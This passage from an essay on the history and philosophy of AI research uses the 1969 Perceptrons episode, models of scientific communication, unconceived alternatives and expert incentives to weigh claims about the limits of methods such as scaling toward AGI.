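Less communication therefore helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data comes in at a time, and the methods are nearly equal in merit. In the slot-machine example, running 100 trials instead of ten cuts the chance that a 6-in-10 method succeeds less than half the time from 17 percent to under 2 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues also note that withholding results is an odd remedy for a shortage of data. They would prefer that researchers keep exploring both options, or that a field have a rule about how much evidence it needs before dropping one. Transient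 diversity was still needed in every version of the model they examined.

### Whether the perceptron case fits

Zollman's main historical example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 an American specialist, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people. According to the usual story, this ended research on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that they do. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this story against 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related word. Researchers had dropped the idea before Palmer's study, much as Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute had dropped neural networks before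 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*.

Radomski and colleagues set two conditions that a real case must meet to illustrate Zollman's effect. A community must pursue and then abandon the better hypothesis. It must also abandon that hypothesis mainly because misleading results spread widely, rather than because of dogmatism, bias or something else.

American AI meets the first condition reasonably well, although neural networks did not become the better tool for most purposes until decades later. It fails the second. The theorems in *Perceptrons* are correct, and the failures to train two layers weren't bad luck, since repeating the experiments with on-off units would have produced the same result. The groups also did not leave because they knew too much about one another's work. Widrow, for instance, left because of his own results. More communication might even have helped, because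 one group had the smooth units and another had the slope-following rule.

The slot machine comparison is also a poor one because a slot machine's odds never change, whereas the return on neural networks grew with computing power and data. A group that made a fair estimate in 1966 would have needed to update it every few years.

The abandonment was also less complete than in the model, since work on neural networks continued in Europe and Japan. Specialists in pattern recognition had understood that the perceptron was one of several ways to build a linear predictor, a rule that adds up weighted evidence. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how they continued to publish work on statistical learning in Soviet and engineering journals while AI researchers turned to symbolic methods. Machine learning researchers took up their work again in the 1980s.

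The model does fit what happened after the main American groups left. Few people in American AI were still producing evidence about layered networks, so a judgement that might have been reasonable for five years lasted fifteen.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

If the groups of the 1960s would have gone on failing, they lacked an idea, and no amount of data on existing methods can measure the chance that a better one exists. Scientists face the same problem when they accept a theory, as they often do, because they have ruled out every rival they could think of. That reasoning is only as good as the list of rivals. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2015) argues that the list has repeatedly been incomplete, because past scientists failed to think of serious theories that the evidence of their own time supported fairly well. He concludes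 that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

Stanford writes about theories of nature, but claims about the limits of a method often have the same form. The failure of every known way to train hidden layers is evidence that no way exists only if the known ways are nearly all the ways there are, which was not true in 1969.

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber answered that a large, well-connected community may search more thoroughly than any individual in it. Stanford replies that three changes have discouraged such searching. Science became a profession, so researchers had to care what colleagues thought of their work. After the Second World War, most research funding came through grants that other specialists review in advance. Then junior scientists went to work on large projects planned by their seniors. At the US National Institutes of Health, researchers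 under 40 won more than half of the competitive grants in 1980 and fewer than 17 percent in 2003.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student, conceived a method for training layered networks in the 1970s, but the field ignored it for more than a decade before the revival. He is the kind of person Stanford worries about. But the label "unconceived alternatives" covers only half of the problem, because a field can also neglect an alternative that someone has already conceived.

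The argument has weaknesses. Moti Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, accuses Stanford of picking the historical episodes that suit him. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* denies that history shows unconceived alternatives in particular fields, but it would still require defenders of a theory to give evidence that no plausible ones remain. That seems the right burden to put on anyone who claims a limit without a proof, though it doesn't tell us how probable the limit is.

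Optimists must meet a similar demand, because people overlook obstacles as well as solutions. When Simon made his twenty-year forecast in 1965, he did not foresee several of the obstacles.

### The ideas that stayed dead

The perceptron controversy is famous because neural networks came back. People write far more about dismissed ideas that later succeed than about those that never recover, so anyone reasoning from well-known cases will overestimate how often experts are wrong to dismiss an idea.

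Selective history can make dismissed ideas look far more promising than they are. Suppose experts dismiss 100 approaches and five later succeed. If historians write about 90 percent of the successes but only 5 percent of the failures, a reader will encounter four or five successes and about five failures. The reader may conclude that half of all dismissed ideas deserve another chance, when only one in twenty succeeded.

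The outsider in the Bayes example started from 50 percent, and the result depends heavily on that number. If only one dismissed approach in ten would ever work, the same majority verdict lowers the chance of success from 10 percent to 6.5 percent. The starting point then affects the result far more than the experts' opinion does, and nobody knows the right starting point for AI. Magnus and Callender argue in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that sweeping arguments from the history of science tend to go wrong by ignoring how common true and false theories were to begin with.

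Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, searched three reference works on science for theories and theoretical entities, got 1,046 entries, and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accept 32 of them, have abandoned three and are debating five. Random sampling is better than collecting anecdotes, but a dictionary of physics or chemistry mostly lists things that physicists or chemists still believe in, so the sample leans towards survivors. It also covers only ideas that scientists once accepted. To measure how often experts wrongly dismiss ideas, one would need a random sample of dismissed ideas, perhaps from grant proposals that reviewers rejected forty years ago, with a record of what became of each. No such sample seems to exist for AI.

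Justified doubts in AI are easy to find, though. Nobody since 1969 has got a single layer with small detectors to recognise connected figures, and nobody ever will. The doubters were also right about large rule-based systems. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that people couldn't write down most of what they know how to do. Some expert systems were useful, such as XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts for each computer order. But XCON grew to thousands of rules, and the company had to keep rewriting them as its products changed. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began entering everyday knowledge by hand in 1984, in the hope that the program would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Decades later his staff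 were still entering it. Language models have since learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary text.

Dreyfus himself was an uneven guide. He was also scornful about computer chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program.

The doubt about rule-based systems rested on better evidence than the doubt about training networks with several layers. Builders had spent years and large budgets on rule-based systems, and the problems they reported got worse as the systems grew. The search for a way to train several layers was short and poorly equipped, and nobody had seen how larger networks behaved. Even the verdict on rules may not be final, because it was based mainly on the cost of having people write and repair them, and programs now write software quickly and cheaply.

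### Who gains from which belief

In the 1960s, critics of perceptrons competed for money with the people building them. Today both sides of the argument over scaling have something at stake. Companies that train large models raise capital on the expectation that larger ones will be worth far more, and their staff often hold shares. Academics without large computers have the opposite interest, because they can contribute little to the main line of work if scale is what matters but have a strong claim on funding if new ideas are needed. Most of the people who answered the AAAI survey were academics.

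Critics can have commercial interests as well. LeCun's new company builds the kind of system he says language models can't replace. Sutskever runs a start-up that can't match the largest laboratories' spending on computers, so it benefits if progress depends more on ideas.

When experts have an interest in a claim, their support for it is weaker evidence, though the claim may still be true. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the head of an AI company would say scaling will succeed if it will, and an 85 percent chance if it won't. Hearing the statement should raise an outsider's confidence in scaling from 50 percent to only 53 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a professor who would call for new ideas in either case. Statements against the speaker's interest are much stronger evidence. Widrow's admission that his group had never trained a layered network is better evidence than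 anything Minsky said about it, and a laboratory's report that its own larger model disappointed would be better evidence today than any critic's essay.

A company that expects scaling to fail would be foolish to pay for the computers, so spending shows more convincingly than talk that the people in charge believe what they say. They could still be wrong, and some of them would be paid well whether or not scaling works.

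### The new orthodoxy

Neural networks now dominate AI as symbolic methods did in 1970, and the pressures that once kept researchers from working on networks could keep them from working on other methods. Graphics chips suit the arithmetic of networks, just as the digital computers of 1965 suited symbolic programs. Students learn the tools that employers want. A new method has to compete with transformers, which thousands of engineers have been tuning since 2017. It is usually tested at a tiny fraction of their size, and comparisons at small size can mislead, as Minsky and Papert found in 1988. Stanford's account of large projects applies almost word for word to a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, since few of the people working on it are free to try something that might waste the money.

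The field has also grown. Tens of thousands of people now publish on AI, so even one percent of them would outnumber the roughly 200 who published on neural networks in 1986. Whether one percent is enough to test an approach that most of the field rejects depends on whether they have the equipment. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare ways to keep a field varied, such as having funders coordinate who works on what. They warn that the same measures can cause harm by slowing agreement on a theory that works. If DARPA had insisted on equal funding for rule-based systems and neural networks since 2012, it would have wasted a lot of money.

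In the bandit model, wrongly dismissing an approach is much more worrying when the dismissal stops people from testing it. Most of the experts AAAI surveyed doubt that scaling will lead to AGI, but companies are paying to try it anyway, so everyone will find out if those experts are wrong. Experts who wrongly dismiss a rival to neural networks that nobody is funding may not find out for decades.

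### Questions to put to a claimed limit

These seven questions can be asked of any claim that a method can't do something. The table applies them to the "sterile" passage in *Perceptrons* and to the majority view in the AAAI survey.

| Question | 1969: extending perceptrons to many layers is "sterile" | 2025: scaling up current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Which method does the claim cover? | All layered machines, though the failures involved on-off units | "Current AI approaches", which each respondent could interpret |
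| Does a proof cover that method? | No, the theorems cover one trained layer | No, the theorems cover single passes and particular tasks |
| Who has tried, and with what means? | Three main groups, for about ten years, with little computing power | Many laboratories, with huge resources, and their models are still improving |
| How independent are the opinions? | Not very, since the groups used the same kind of unit | Unknown, but respondents had read much the same results |
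| Who says so against their own interest? | Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group, about the training problem | Few respondents, since most were academics |
| Who would find out if the claim were wrong? | Hardly anyone in American AI | The companies that keep building larger models |
| What result would refute it? | A layered network that learns something useful that one layer can't | None that everyone would accept, because AGI had no agreed definition |

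The 1969 claim is weakest on whether anyone would have discovered it was wrong. It could be refuted, and a system like NETtalk would have been evidence against it, but for years few people could build one.

By contrast, many people are testing the 2025 claim, but they could still argue indefinitely about what the results show. To fix this, its supporters could adopt the LEAP panel's definition of AGI. They would also have to list the approaches they mean, say whether these include reasoning models and tool use, and give a year. Some of the 76 percent would probably withdraw their support once they saw the list.
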